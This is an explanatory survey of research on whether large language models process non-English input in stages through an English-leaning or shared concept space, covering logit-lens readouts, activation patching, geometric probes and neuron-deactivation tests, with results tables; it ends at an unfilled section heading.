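# Staged workflow models of multilingual processing in large language models

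## The staged account and what it claims

Staged workflow models are hypotheses about how a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text, handles languages other than English. According to these hypotheses, the early layers convert the input into a form that many languages share, the middle layers do the task in that form, and the late layers turn the result into the language of the answer. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes this account to five papers from 2024 and 2025, which differ on what the shared form is.

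The idea grew out of a puzzle about training data. English made up 89.7 per cent of the text on which Meta trained Llama 2, an open model that much of this research uses, and German only 0.17 per cent. In PaLM, a Google model from 2022, Swahili accounted for 0.005 per cent. Yet such models do respectable work in these languages. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced a benchmark to measure how respectable: MGSM, short for Multilingual Grade School Math, consists of 250 English word problems that professional translators put into ten other languages, Swahili among them. PaLM solved 35.2 per cent of the Swahili problems when it wrote out its reasoning in Swahili, 44.4 per cent when it reasoned in English, and 51.2 per cent when Google Translate first turned the problem into English. (Newer models have nearly used the benchmark up. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) gives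 Qwen 3.5 27B, an open Chinese model, 98.4 per cent in English and 91.9 in Swahili.)

So a detour through English helped. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked whether models take such a detour inside the network without being told to. The answer depends on whether the processing has stages at all and whether the middle stage is English. These are separate questions, because a model could have distinct stages with nothing English about the middle one, or English-like states at every depth and no stages.

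### Inside the model

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Text in rare languages tends to break into more pieces. For PaLM, a worked example for MGSM averaged 95 tokens in English, 130 in Swahili and 199 in Telugu. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. The smallest Llama 2 has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

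Each layer computes an update and adds it to each token's hidden state. If h(j) is a token's hidden state after layer j, then h(j) = h(j − 1) + u(j), where the update u(j) depends on the states of that token and all earlier tokens. To produce the update, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's state separately. After the last layer, the output head, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

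Suppose someone asks a model a problem from the MGSM prompts in Swahili: "Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each. How many does he have now?" The model should reply with a Swahili sentence that contains the number 11. According to the staged account, the early layers (the input stage) combine the tokens of the Swahili for "tennis balls" into a hidden state close to the one that the English or German words would get. The middle stage computes 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11, and the output stage finds Swahili words for the reply. The model repeats all three stages for each token of the reply. MGSM keeps its answers as Arabic numerals in every language, so MGSM scores provide little evidence about the output stage.

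Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can appear to follow the same stages. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes three steps: such a model understands the question, reasons in a dominant language such as English or Chinese, and replies in the user's language. But these steps occur over the course of the written text, while the staged account concerns the sequence of layers that compute a single token. A model might write its working in Swahili while its middle layers lean towards English. The language in which a model reasons best in writing therefore does not establish what its layers do. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reports that LLM-jp, a model with a large share of Japanese in its training data, does best on MGSM when it writes its reasoning in Japanese. This result is mainly evidence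 about the effect of training data.

### Ways to intervene

Researchers test the account by changing something inside a model. The slowest method is fine-tuning, which permanently changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of texts. The other methods involve no further training.

Researchers deactivate a component by setting it to zero or to its average value, then observe what stops working. The component may be a whole block or a single neuron. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count one row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron.

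Activation patching is more delicate, because it replaces one hidden state with another from a different run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its hidden states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one hidden state with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied state carried the identity of the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If "Il Colosseo è dentro" replaces the Louvre sentence, the landmark stays the same while the language changes, so the procedure finds states that carry the language of the prompt. Copying from a run that works into one that fails tests whether a state is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs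 that state.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to separate language from meaning in Llama 2 7B. Their source prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and their target prompt was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's hidden state from source to target, one layer at a time. Up to layer 11, the copy made no difference and the model produced "lemon" in Chinese. Between layers 12 and 16, it produced "lemon" in Italian, combining the target prompt's concept with the source prompt's output language. After layer 16, it produced "book" in Italian. The output language had therefore entered the hidden state several layers before the concept did.

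*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) notes that its own patching experiments reveal what information is available in a hidden state at some depth, but that the model may have computed that information somewhere else.

A steering vector v is a direction that the experimenter adds to a hidden state while the model runs: h′(j) = h(j) + αv, where α sets the strength. Experimenters often compute v by averaging the hidden states over each of two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Qian and Scherrer did this with translation prompts in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, subtracting the average for prompts with other target languages from the average for prompts that asked for English. When they added the difference about halfway up the network, 76 to 97 per cent of the outputs were in English, compared with at most 5 per cent without it.

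### Three versions of the claim

Zhao and colleagues make the boldest claim, which may be called the translation version. They say the model turns the question into English, reasons in English and translates the result back. They name this the multilingual workflow, or MWork, and add that within the middle stage the attention blocks reason in English, while the feed-forward blocks supply knowledge held in many languages. But they sometimes say the early layers convert a query into English and sometimes into "a unified representation", which is a much weaker claim than the translation version.

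Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers of Llama 2 handle concepts rather than the words of any language. In their account, the hidden state for a concept is closer to the English word for it than to the Chinese or German one, which they attribute to the amount of English in the training data. They also found that much of the hidden state lies in directions that have almost no effect on the next word, which would be hard to explain if the state simply encoded an English word.

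The Swahili verb "ananunua" shows the difference between translating into English sentences and having concepts that are merely close to English words. The verb means "he buys" or "she buys", since Swahili does not mark gender there. If it appeared in an arithmetic problem, a model that translated the problem into English sentences would normally have to choose "he" or "she" before starting on the arithmetic. A model that only had concepts close to English words would not need to choose.

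The neutral version gives English no special place. Dumas and colleagues come closest to stating it formally. They consider a hidden state that is the sum of a concept part and a language part, which lie in perpendicular subspaces so that either can change without the other. The rival hypothesis is that a concept is always represented together with its language, and that the model has a separate mapping for each language pair, such as from German "book" to Italian "book". In that case, averaging the states for "book" over several languages should produce a muddled representation, but Llama 2 7B translated better with the average. This is good evidence for shared concepts but weaker evidence for neutrality, because a space shared by all languages can still be biased towards one of them.

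The three versions make different predictions. In the table, a "readout" is any method that assigns a language to an intermediate hidden state. The best known is the logit lens, which applies the output head to hidden states from before the last layer.

| Version | Readout from the middle layers | Deactivation in the middle layers | Training with little or no English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | English words, whatever the language of the question | Loss of English neurons ruins arithmetic in every language; loss of Swahili neurons hardly affects it | Another dominant language must take over as the pivot |
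| English-leaning | Mostly English words, because they lie nearest | Damage hurts all languages, and English neurons matter more widely than those of other languages | The lean weakens or moves towards whatever language dominates |
| Neutral | No consistent favourite, after allowing for any bias in the output head | Damage hurts all languages about equally, and no language's own neurons matter much | The shared space forms anyway, with no favourite |

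Readouts are the weakest way to choose between the versions. English words should appear in the middle layers under both the translation version and the English-leaning version, and even a neutral space might look English through an output head that favours common English tokens. Deactivation is stronger evidence because it tests what the model needs, but MWork is still compatible with some loss of performance. Its multilingual feed-forward blocks imply that losing Swahili neurons in the middle layers should hurt answers to factual questions, but not the tennis-ball sum.

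The last column already poses a problem for a literal English pivot. Zhao and colleagues themselves report that in Chinese Llama, a bilingual model, Chinese is the main language of reasoning for every input language. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, found two latent languages in LLM-jp, whose training data was half English and half Japanese. The middle layers favoured Japanese when the output was to be Chinese, and English when it was to be French. A preference that depends on the training mix and the similarity between languages can explain this result, but a single fixed pivot cannot.

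There is also support for the neutral version. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used transcoders, which are sparse, more readable stand-ins for a model's feed-forward blocks. According to a review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the shared middle space appeared even where English did not dominate the training data. This does not show that the space would appear without English, and LLM-jp was trained on as much English as Japanese. A model trained on no English would be a cleaner test.

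### What it would take for the stages to be separable

Which version is right doesn't settle how separable the stages are. "Separable" can mean at least four things, and a model's stages might be separable in some of these senses but not others.

The first is that stage boundaries are stable within a model. A stage should end at roughly the same layer for Swahili as for French, and for arithmetic as for summaries, though that layer can differ between models. Qian and Scherrer's results for Gemma 3 4B are mixed. Content became available at layer 17 of 34 in both translation and reading comprehension, which is consistent with stable boundaries. But a patch could switch the output to English from about layer 16, and to most other languages only from layers 22 to 24. In Llama 3.1 8B, the switch to English happened gradually over several layers, so any exact boundary there is partly the researcher's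 choice.

The staged account also predicts that deactivating the parts that serve one stage will remove that stage's function and spare the rest. A model with damaged Swahili input neurons should misread the tennis-ball question in Swahili, yet still solve it in English and write decent Swahili. Null results are hard to interpret, though. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when others fail, and cite a study in which these compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. A component may therefore play a large role even if deactivating it reduces performance only slightly.

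A more practical test is to swap layers between models. If the stages are cleanly separable, combining the early and late layers of a model fine-tuned on Swahili with the middle layers of a sibling fine-tuned on mathematics should produce a model that does mathematics in Swahili. Success would not be conclusive, because two models fine-tuned from the same parent remain much alike, and their layers might fit together even if the parent had no stages. Stronger evidence would be a swap that works at the predicted boundaries and fails at others.

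The strictest requirement is that no needed computation bypasses a stage. Because every layer adds to the hidden state, whatever layer 2 contributed can still be there at layer 30. The numeral 5 could be carried from the question to the reply this way, unchanged by the middle layers, without violating the requirement. But the requirement would be violated if Swahili-specific machinery settled the meaning of an ambiguous Swahili word, or computed part of the sum, and fed the result directly to the output stage. Path patching can look for such routes. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, whereas a path patch lets the changed state reach only one chosen later component. If a change in the early layers still alters the answer when the middle layers are held fixed and the change can reach the output stage only directly, then the middle stage does not perform all the computation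 that the account assigns to it.

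## Reading the language of each layer through the output vocabulary

Hidden states have no language labels, so researchers need to turn them into words before assigning them a language. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this with the model's own output head. The output head accepts a state from any layer because hidden states have the same length at every depth.

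### How the readout works

If h is the hidden state after some layer and W_U is the output head, the logit lens computes

p = softmax(W_U h).

The model's final normalisation first rescales h. Multiplying W_U by the rescaled h then gives each token a score, called a logit, which is large when the rescaled h points in roughly the same direction as that token's row of W_U. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. At the last layer, p is the model's real prediction, and at an earlier layer it is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

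Training does nothing to make those early predictions sensible, and for some models they aren't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives implausible results for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. In one GPT-Neo model, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. The paper's remedy is the tuned lens, which gives each layer j its own correction, a matrix A_j and a vector b_j:

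p = softmax(W_U (A_j h + b_j)).

Researchers freeze the model's weights and train only the tuned lens's corrections, so that the prediction from layer j is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens predicts text much better than the logit lens, and its output is closer to the last layer's.

The tuned lens's training is a drawback when looking for a latent language. If a middle layer encodes the English word "flower" and the model goes on to write "花", the Chinese word, the lens is trained to turn the English word into the Chinese one, so the English would vanish from the readout. Wendler and colleagues therefore used the plain logit lens.

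### Three phases in Llama 2

Their study, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, covered all three sizes of Llama 2, with 32, 40 and 80 layers. Many tokens belong to no single language ("an" is common in English, French and German), so they needed prompts with one obvious next word whose language was beyond doubt. They set three tasks:

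- For translation, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese equivalents and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for which the model had to supply "花".
- For repetition, the layout was the same but both columns were in Chinese, so the model only had to copy.
- For the cloze task, the prompt gave two descriptions with their answers and then a third without one, for instance of a thing that people give as a gift and find in gardens.

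Chinese was the cleanest case. The researchers found 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They also used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, but most of the Russian words and many of the others break into several tokens. To handle these, they added up the probability of every token that could begin the word w in language ℓ:

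P(ℓ) = sum of p(t) over all tokens t in Start(w).

For "flower", Start(w) includes "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", with or without a space in front. For "花", it includes the character itself and the first byte of its computer encoding. The researchers discarded any word that began with the same token as its English translation, as "photographier" does with "photograph". The sum slightly overestimates the word's probability, since "f" could also be the start of "fish". The English and Chinese totals need not add up to 1, because most of the probability may fall on unrelated tokens.

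When the smallest Llama 2 model translated "fleur" into Chinese, its last layer ranked "花" highest, while intermediate layers ranked "flower" highest. Average probabilities over 353 prompts, which asked for Chinese translations of German, French and Russian words, followed the same pattern in all three model sizes. Through the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose steeply and then began to fall, while the Chinese word's slowly grew. The Chinese word then overtook the English one, and its probability rose sharply over the last five layers.

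The English phase was weaker when the model only had to copy a word. In German, French and Russian, the English word's probability still rose first, but in Chinese the English and Chinese words rose together. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how words are split into tokens, since every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 55 per cent of the French words and 13 per cent of the Russian. Their test on Estonian makes this doubtful. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet when the smallest Llama 2 copied Estonian, the Estonian word overtook the English one in the intermediate layers, much as the Chinese word had. When the model translated into Estonian, the English word still rose first. Mistral 7B behaved like Llama 2 on the Chinese tasks.

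### Why "concept space" and not English

It is tempting to conclude that Llama 2 finds the English word and then translates it. Wendler and colleagues resisted this, mainly because of a geometric measure that they call token energy. It compares the directions of a hidden state and of the rows of the output head:

E(h)² = (average of cos² between h and each row) ÷ (average of cos² between pairs of rows).

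A value of 1 means that the state lies as close to the vocabulary as a typical token does. A value of 0 means that it is perpendicular to every token and has no effect on the immediate prediction, although later layers may still use it. The largest Llama 2, translating into Chinese, gave these results:

| Layers | Entropy of the next-token prediction | Token energy | Language ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
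| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how uncertain the prediction is. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, entropy would be about 15 bits, so 14 bits is close to a random guess, while 1 to 2 bits is like choosing among two to four tokens.

English therefore leads in layers whose states mostly point away from all words. This is why the researchers think the middle layers hold concepts that merely lie near English words. They suggest that the rest of the state carries the context and the language to answer in. They call the three phases "input space", "concept space" and "output space". In their simplified picture, the state moves over a globe. The words lie around the equator, with English on one side and Chinese on the other, and a scale of sweetness runs from front to back. The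 state starts at the north pole, far from every word, and moves towards sweetness. This brings it closer to "sweet" than to the Chinese word, because the English word has the larger sweetness component. In the last layers, the state moves along the equator to the Chinese side.

Token energy is weaker evidence than it looks. It reaches only 30 per cent in the last ten layers, when the model is settling on a particular Chinese word, so a state can settle on a word while most of its content lies elsewhere. The low figure in the middle layers therefore rules out a state that consists only of an English word, but the state could still contain an English word among other things.

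### Which words, and in which models

Nearly all of these tests asked for one word, usually a noun. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens to whole sentences instead. They had each of four models write 720 sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin from open-ended prompts. For each word a model wrote, they listed the English words the lens had decoded from its layers and asked GPT-4o to grade the closest match from 1 to 5. They counted a word as passing through English if the grade was 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation). They checked 100 samples by hand.

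Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, continued a French sentence about a boat with "eau au calme du lac. Le soleil". The lens decoded "water", "lake" and "sun" in English before the model wrote the French nouns, but no English equivalent preceded "du" or "le". More generally, the lens often decoded English equivalents first for nouns and verbs, but in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 35B it seldom did so for prepositions, determiners and conjunctions. This is a problem for the translation version of the staged account, because a complete English sentence in the middle layers would have included "of" and "the". The pattern makes more sense if the middle layers hold concepts that lie near English words. "Du" expresses hardly any concept, and its form depends on the gender of "lac", while English nouns have no grammatical gender.

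In an odder Dutch example, the English word "growing" appeared several tokens before Llama 3.1 wrote "kweken" ("to grow"). Schut and colleagues suggest that the model may plan some words ahead in English. If so, an English word in the readout is not always a step towards the next token.

When the four models wrote Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English was 71 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 and 41 per cent in Aya. The share roughly falls as the number of languages each model officially covers rises, from one for Gemma to 23 for Aya. Schut and colleagues also wonder whether smaller models rely on English more because they have less room for separate representations. Aya does not fit that idea well, as it has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 but passes through English least.

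Some of the matches are uninformative because words like "water" are the same in Dutch and English. Mandarin has no such overlap, so shared spellings cannot explain its figures. A bigger worry is that the grading was loose. Schut and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to accept "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop", which means "on which", and one sufficiently close word anywhere on the list was enough for a match. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models and kinds of words than for measuring how much English there is. Schut and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that models make decisions about meaning in a space closest to English. They support it with a separate experiment in which steering vectors computed from English text worked best.

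If the English comes from the training data, other data should produce other languages. Zhong and colleagues compared three models of 13 billion parameters. Llama 2 was trained on hardly any Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90 per cent of them Japanese, while LLM-jp was trained from the start on an even mix of English and Japanese. Because Japanese words often take several tokens, the researchers calculated a whole word's probability at a given layer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ), feeding each token back into the model before reading the probability of the next. To tell Japanese from Chinese, they chose 166 words that are written differently in the two languages, such as 原則 and 原则 ("principle").

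When the answer was to be in Japanese, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured English, while those of Swallow showed both English and Japanese. In LLM-jp, English was almost absent from the repetition and cloze tasks. Only about 4 per cent of Swallow's training data was Japanese, counting Llama 2's original two trillion tokens, but that was enough for Japanese to appear in the middle layers. When the answer was to be in French or Chinese, Swallow mixed English and Japanese, with English ahead. In translation between French and Chinese, Japanese was unexpectedly more prominent when the target was French. The researchers suspect that French–Chinese word pairs in the training data caused this, but could not check.

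A follow-up by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, added models for Chinese, French and Arabic. Most English-centric models that were further trained in another language still relied mainly on English. Models trained on a balanced mix from the start relied mostly on their other language, except for a French model whose results the researchers attributed to words shared by French and English. When the balanced models translated, the main language in the lens output shifted from whichever of the model's two main languages was more like the source, to the one more like the target, and then to the target itself. In translating from French to Chinese, LLM-jp would thus go from English to Japanese to Chinese. A middle stage that favoured the same language throughout would not produce this sequence.

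Part of the lean towards English is in content as well as vocabulary. In their earlier paper, Zhong and colleagues asked Llama 2 in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. The answer is April, but the middle layers favoured September, when American schools start, and only the later layers corrected this. If the output head had merely preferred English tokens, the middle layers would have shown "April" in English. The follow-up expanded the test from this single question to 49, with "our country" in place of the country's name. Llama 2's middle layers again tended towards American answers to questions in Japanese, while those of Swallow and LLM-jp favoured Japanese answers. When the questions were in English, all three models leaned towards American answers.

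### Probes that disagree

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated the translation task on newer models, with English as neither source nor target. Llama 2 7B gave English words a fairly high probability across its layers. That probability was lower in Aya 23 8B and lowest in Apertus 8B, a Swiss model built for many languages. In Apertus, the probability of target-language words also rose earlier. These results agree with the older work, but they all depend on using the output head to read the layers.

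The researchers then applied a probe that does not use the output head at all. They collected the hidden states that a model produces for texts in each language, up to 100 texts per language, and described each language's states at each layer as a bell-shaped cloud with a mean and a spread. Together the clouds form a Gaussian mixture model. For a new hidden state h, the probe computes

q(ℓ) = N_ℓ(h) ÷ (sum of N_m(h) over all candidate languages m),

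where N_ℓ(h) is the density of language ℓ's cloud at h. A state counts as Turkish if it lies where Turkish text usually puts it, whatever word the output head would produce from it.

To compare this with the output head on ordinary text, where there is no single right answer, they decoded short continuations from the intermediate states with both the raw logit lens and the tuned lens, then used the program GlotLID to identify the language of each continuation. The study included up to 12 models, from GPT-2 to Apertus, and up to 27 languages.

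They summarised the results with four measures. Entropy, computed over languages instead of tokens, is high when a probe spreads its estimate over many languages. Dominance is the share of the top language. The pivot rate is the fraction of prompts for which the top language is not the one the task calls for. Agreement is how often two probes give the same top language.

Suppose that, for a Turkish prompt, one probe gives 50 per cent Turkish, 30 English and 20 French, while another gives 50 per cent English, 30 Turkish and 20 French. Both results have a dominance of 0.5 and an entropy of about 1.5 bits, but the two probes give different dominant languages, and only the second result is a pivot. A pivot in this sense can be to any language, so a high pivot rate alone is not evidence that the pivot language is English.

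On questions in ten languages other than English, the raw logit lens assigned a large share of the probability to English, more than in the fixed-answer translation task. The tuned lens moved probability towards the prompt's language, as Wendler and colleagues had feared. The geometric probe also gave English a smaller share and the prompt's language a larger one than the raw lens did, particularly between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. The probe and the raw lens differed most in models of moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1 8B, where the lens still showed a strong English presence while the probe already favoured the prompt's language.

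The geometric probe also placed the mixing of languages earlier. In Llama 2 and Aya, dominance dropped sharply near the first layers and recovered from the middle onwards, whereas the decoding probes' readings generally changed much later. In Apertus, dominance stayed low until late in the network, and almost all its pivots were to languages other than English. OLMo 2 7B, an open American model, showed no clear mixing phase, since its languages stayed apart at nearly every depth. If the geometric probe is right, OLMo 2 does not go through the sequence expected under the staged account, in which languages are separate, then mixed, then separate again.

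The probes still disagreed when the researchers changed the subject of the questions or the list of languages, and the curves kept their shape. Instruction tuning made little difference. The probes also agreed poorly across checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Apertus ranging from 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens.

The geometric probe is not necessarily the correct one. Its shares must add up to 100 per cent, so it assigns a language even to a state that resembles none of the candidates. It may also detect a text's script or tokenization rather than its language. Traces of a Turkish prompt that persist from earlier layers could also place a state in the Turkish cloud, even if the model is not processing it in a specifically Turkish way. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a latent language directly, so they can show that the probes disagree but not which is right.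 They ran no causal tests and mostly used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### What the output head adds, and what remains

An output head can show English where the computation is not in English, and a little arithmetic explains how. Let w_EN and w_ZH be the rows for "flower" and "花". According to the logit lens, the odds of English over Chinese are

p_EN ÷ p_ZH = e^(h · (w_EN − w_ZH)).

Suppose a state h holds the concept of a flower and no information about language. If the row for "flower" points more strongly along the concept than the row for "花" does, which is likely after training on 90 per cent English, the English logit will be higher. The softmax turns a logit difference of 3 into odds of about 20 to 1. If the two words share all the probability, the lens then shows 95 per cent English, even though the model has not chosen a language or translated anything.

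The output head also does not detect information outside the directions it uses. In the patching experiments of Dumas and colleagues, the hidden state of Llama 2 7B already carried the output language by layers 12 to 16, yet the logit lens gives that language a high probability only in the last few layers. The state at layer 20 may therefore already contain information about the output language even if the logit lens shows English.

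Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. Swallow's further training changed its middle layers but also expanded its vocabulary from Llama 2's 32,000 tokens to 43,176. Some of the extra Japanese in its readout may therefore come from an output head with better Japanese tokens.

A general preference for English tokens could not produce these readouts, because it would bring up common words like "the" at every layer. Instead, the middle layers show "flower" when the answer is "花" and "lake" when it is "lac". The content of the answer is thus available well before the word in the right language becomes the most likely next token, which is good evidence for a separate output stage. The logit lens offers very little evidence about the input stage, because its output is close to noise through the first half of Llama 2, and a state that the output head cannot decode might serve almost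 any function.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, report that predictions inside reasoning models develop in much the same way in every language and broadly align with English. They take this as a sign of an English-centred pathway. Any shared middle stage, even a language-neutral one, would produce the similarity between languages, so that similarity alone does not show that the pathway is centred on English. The output head and the geometric probe give different results on that question.

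## Testing the stages by switching off language-specific neurons

Unlike a readout, deactivation can test what a model needs. Zhao and colleagues developed their multilingual workflow hypothesis, MWork, from a readout and then tested it by deactivation.

Zhao and colleagues gave two models questions in languages other than English and decoded the hidden states after each layer into tokens. Their released code keeps the 100 highest-scoring tokens at each position. They used a language detector to sort these into English and non-English, and treated any token it classified with low confidence as a non-word. Non-English tokens dominated the early and last layers, and English tokens dominated the middle layers.

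The early part of this curve is doubtful. Wendler and colleagues found that predictions from the first half of Llama 2 are close to random, and random tokens from other languages would count as non-English here. Zhao and colleagues also used different models for the two experiments. They took the readout from Vicuna 13B and BLOOMZ 7.1B, but ran the deactivation tests on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on Llama 2.

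The researchers call MWork's three stages understanding, task-solving and generation. They divided the middle stage between attention and feed-forward blocks after counting language-specific neurons in Mistral. The count fell in the middle layers for attention blocks but stayed about the same across all layers for feed-forward blocks. Earlier research had also linked attention to reasoning and feed-forward blocks to stored facts. The researchers interpreted the drop in the attention blocks as a sign of reasoning in English, but it could also occur if those blocks reasoned in no particular language.

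### How the method finds neurons

The researchers call their detection method Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection, or PLND. It measures how much a layer's output changes when one neuron N is missing:

Imp(N | c) = ‖T∖N(h) − T(h)‖.

Here c is a document, h is the hidden state that enters the layer, T(h) is the layer's normal output, and T∖N(h) is its output with N's weights set to zero. The double bars mean the length of the difference between the two outputs. N counts as a German neuron if Imp(N | c) reaches a threshold ε for every German document c. The documents came from a collection of web text, with 20,000 each in Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and 180,000 in English.

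Removing neurons one at a time would take a separate calculation for every neuron and document. In a feed-forward block, a shortcut gives the same answer. The block computes a vector a, which has 11,008 entries in Vicuna 7B, and its output is the sum of a(k) × row k of a final matrix, W_down. Zeroing neuron k in the matrix before it makes a(k) zero and removes exactly one term from the sum. For a single token, therefore,

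Imp(k | c) = |a(k)| × ‖row k of W_down‖,

and one ordinary run of the model supplies every a(k) at once.

Attention is harder to handle because a softmax turns raw scores into the weights that set how much a token draws on each earlier token. For neurons that feed into those scores, PLND computes the attention weights with and without the neuron and uses the distance between them to estimate the change in the layer's output. This distance isn't on the same scale as the feed-forward measure, so a single threshold could not be applied fairly to both. The code released by Zhao and colleagues instead keeps a fixed number of top-ranked neurons per layer, by default 1,000 for attention and 2,000 for the feed-forward block.

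The definition does not compare one language with another, so a neuron that is vital in every language will pass the test for German. Experiments still have to show that the neurons it selects are language-specific.

In the first experiment, the researchers deactivated a language's neurons, about 0.13 per cent of the total, and asked Vicuna and Mistral for one-sentence summaries of articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its word sequence a summary shares with a reference summary. Vicuna's average score fell from 26.6 to 0.37 and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21. Deactivating the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the averages at 26.7 and 25.7.

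Random neurons are a weak control, however, because PLND picks neurons that change a layer's output a lot, and most random neurons change it very little. A fairer control would be neurons that have as much influence but aren't tied to a language.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether their sets of language-specific neurons were full of general-purpose ones. In Mistral, neurons shared by all the languages made up only 0.02 per cent of the total. The average arithmetic score in languages other than English was 18.7 per cent when the researchers left these shared neurons intact and 18.3 per cent when they deactivated them too. But neither test deactivated the attention neurons in the middle layers, which most needed checking.

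### Four tests and a difference score

The researchers tested the input and output stages with one benchmark each and the middle stage with two. XQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, tests understanding in the input stage. For the middle stage, MGSM tests reasoning and X-CSQA tests knowledge with commonsense questions. XLSum, the source of the summaries, tests generation in the output stage. For each language other than English, the researchers deactivated that language's neurons in some of the layers, then tested the model in that language and in English. Both models have 32 layers. The input stage was the first eight layers in Vicuna and the first six in Mistral, and the output stage was the last two in Vicuna and the last three in Mistral.

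To summarise each result, they subtracted one change from the other:

D = (English after − English before) − (others after − others before).

D is large when English scores change little and the other languages' scores fall sharply. In the test of Vicuna's input stage, the English score fell from 57.5 to 56.5 and the average for the other languages fell from 53.9 to 46.0, so D = −1.0 − (−7.9) = 6.9. The paper reports 7.4 because it gives the English loss as 0.5, which doesn't match its own baseline. Several other reported differences are also slightly off, so the table below lists them all, in points, as recomputed from the published averages.

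| Benchmark | Neurons deactivated | Vicuna: English | Vicuna: others | Vicuna: D | Mistral: English | Mistral: others | Mistral: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | Input stage | −1.0 | −7.9 | +6.9 | −0.9 | −7.3 | +6.4 |
| XQuAD | Middle stage | −16.6 | −15.3 | −1.3 | −3.9 | −8.6 | +4.7 |
| XQuAD | Output stage | +0.4 | −1.1 | +1.5 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| MGSM | Middle stage | −13.2 | −9.7 | −3.5 | −7.8 | −7.9 | +0.1 |
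| MGSM | Random, middle stage | −2.0 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −6.8 | −2.3 | −4.5 |
| MGSM | Input and output stages | −2.3 | −4.8 | +2.5 | −2.0 | −8.2 | +6.2 |
| MGSM | All but middle attention | −1.4 | −5.3 | +3.9 | +0.2 | −8.0 | +8.2 |
| X-CSQA | Middle attention | −24.1 | −9.2 | −14.9 | −10.5 | −8.6 | −1.9 |
| X-CSQA | Middle feed-forward | −0.3 | −2.0 | +1.7 | −0.5 | −2.4 | +1.9 |
| XLSum | Output stage | 0.0 | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.3 | −1.5 | +1.8 |

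MWork predicts that deactivating language-specific neurons will produce a high D in the input stage on XQuAD, in the middle feed-forward blocks on X-CSQA and in the output stage on XLSum. Its prediction for reasoning is less direct. If the middle attention blocks handle reasoning in English whatever the input language, deactivating neurons there should hurt every language, while deactivating them everywhere else should spare English. As predicted, D on MGSM was highest in both models when the researchers deactivated language-specific neurons everywhere except in the middle attention blocks. In slides about the work, *How do LLMs handle multilingualism?*, they describe the framework as "(basically) verified".

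One weakness of D is that it compares point losses from different starting scores. When Vicuna lost its middle-stage neurons, English fell by more points on MGSM than the other languages did, which makes D negative. But the other languages lost a larger share of their score, falling 74 per cent from 13.1, while English fell 65 per cent from 20.4.

### How much of this supports MWork

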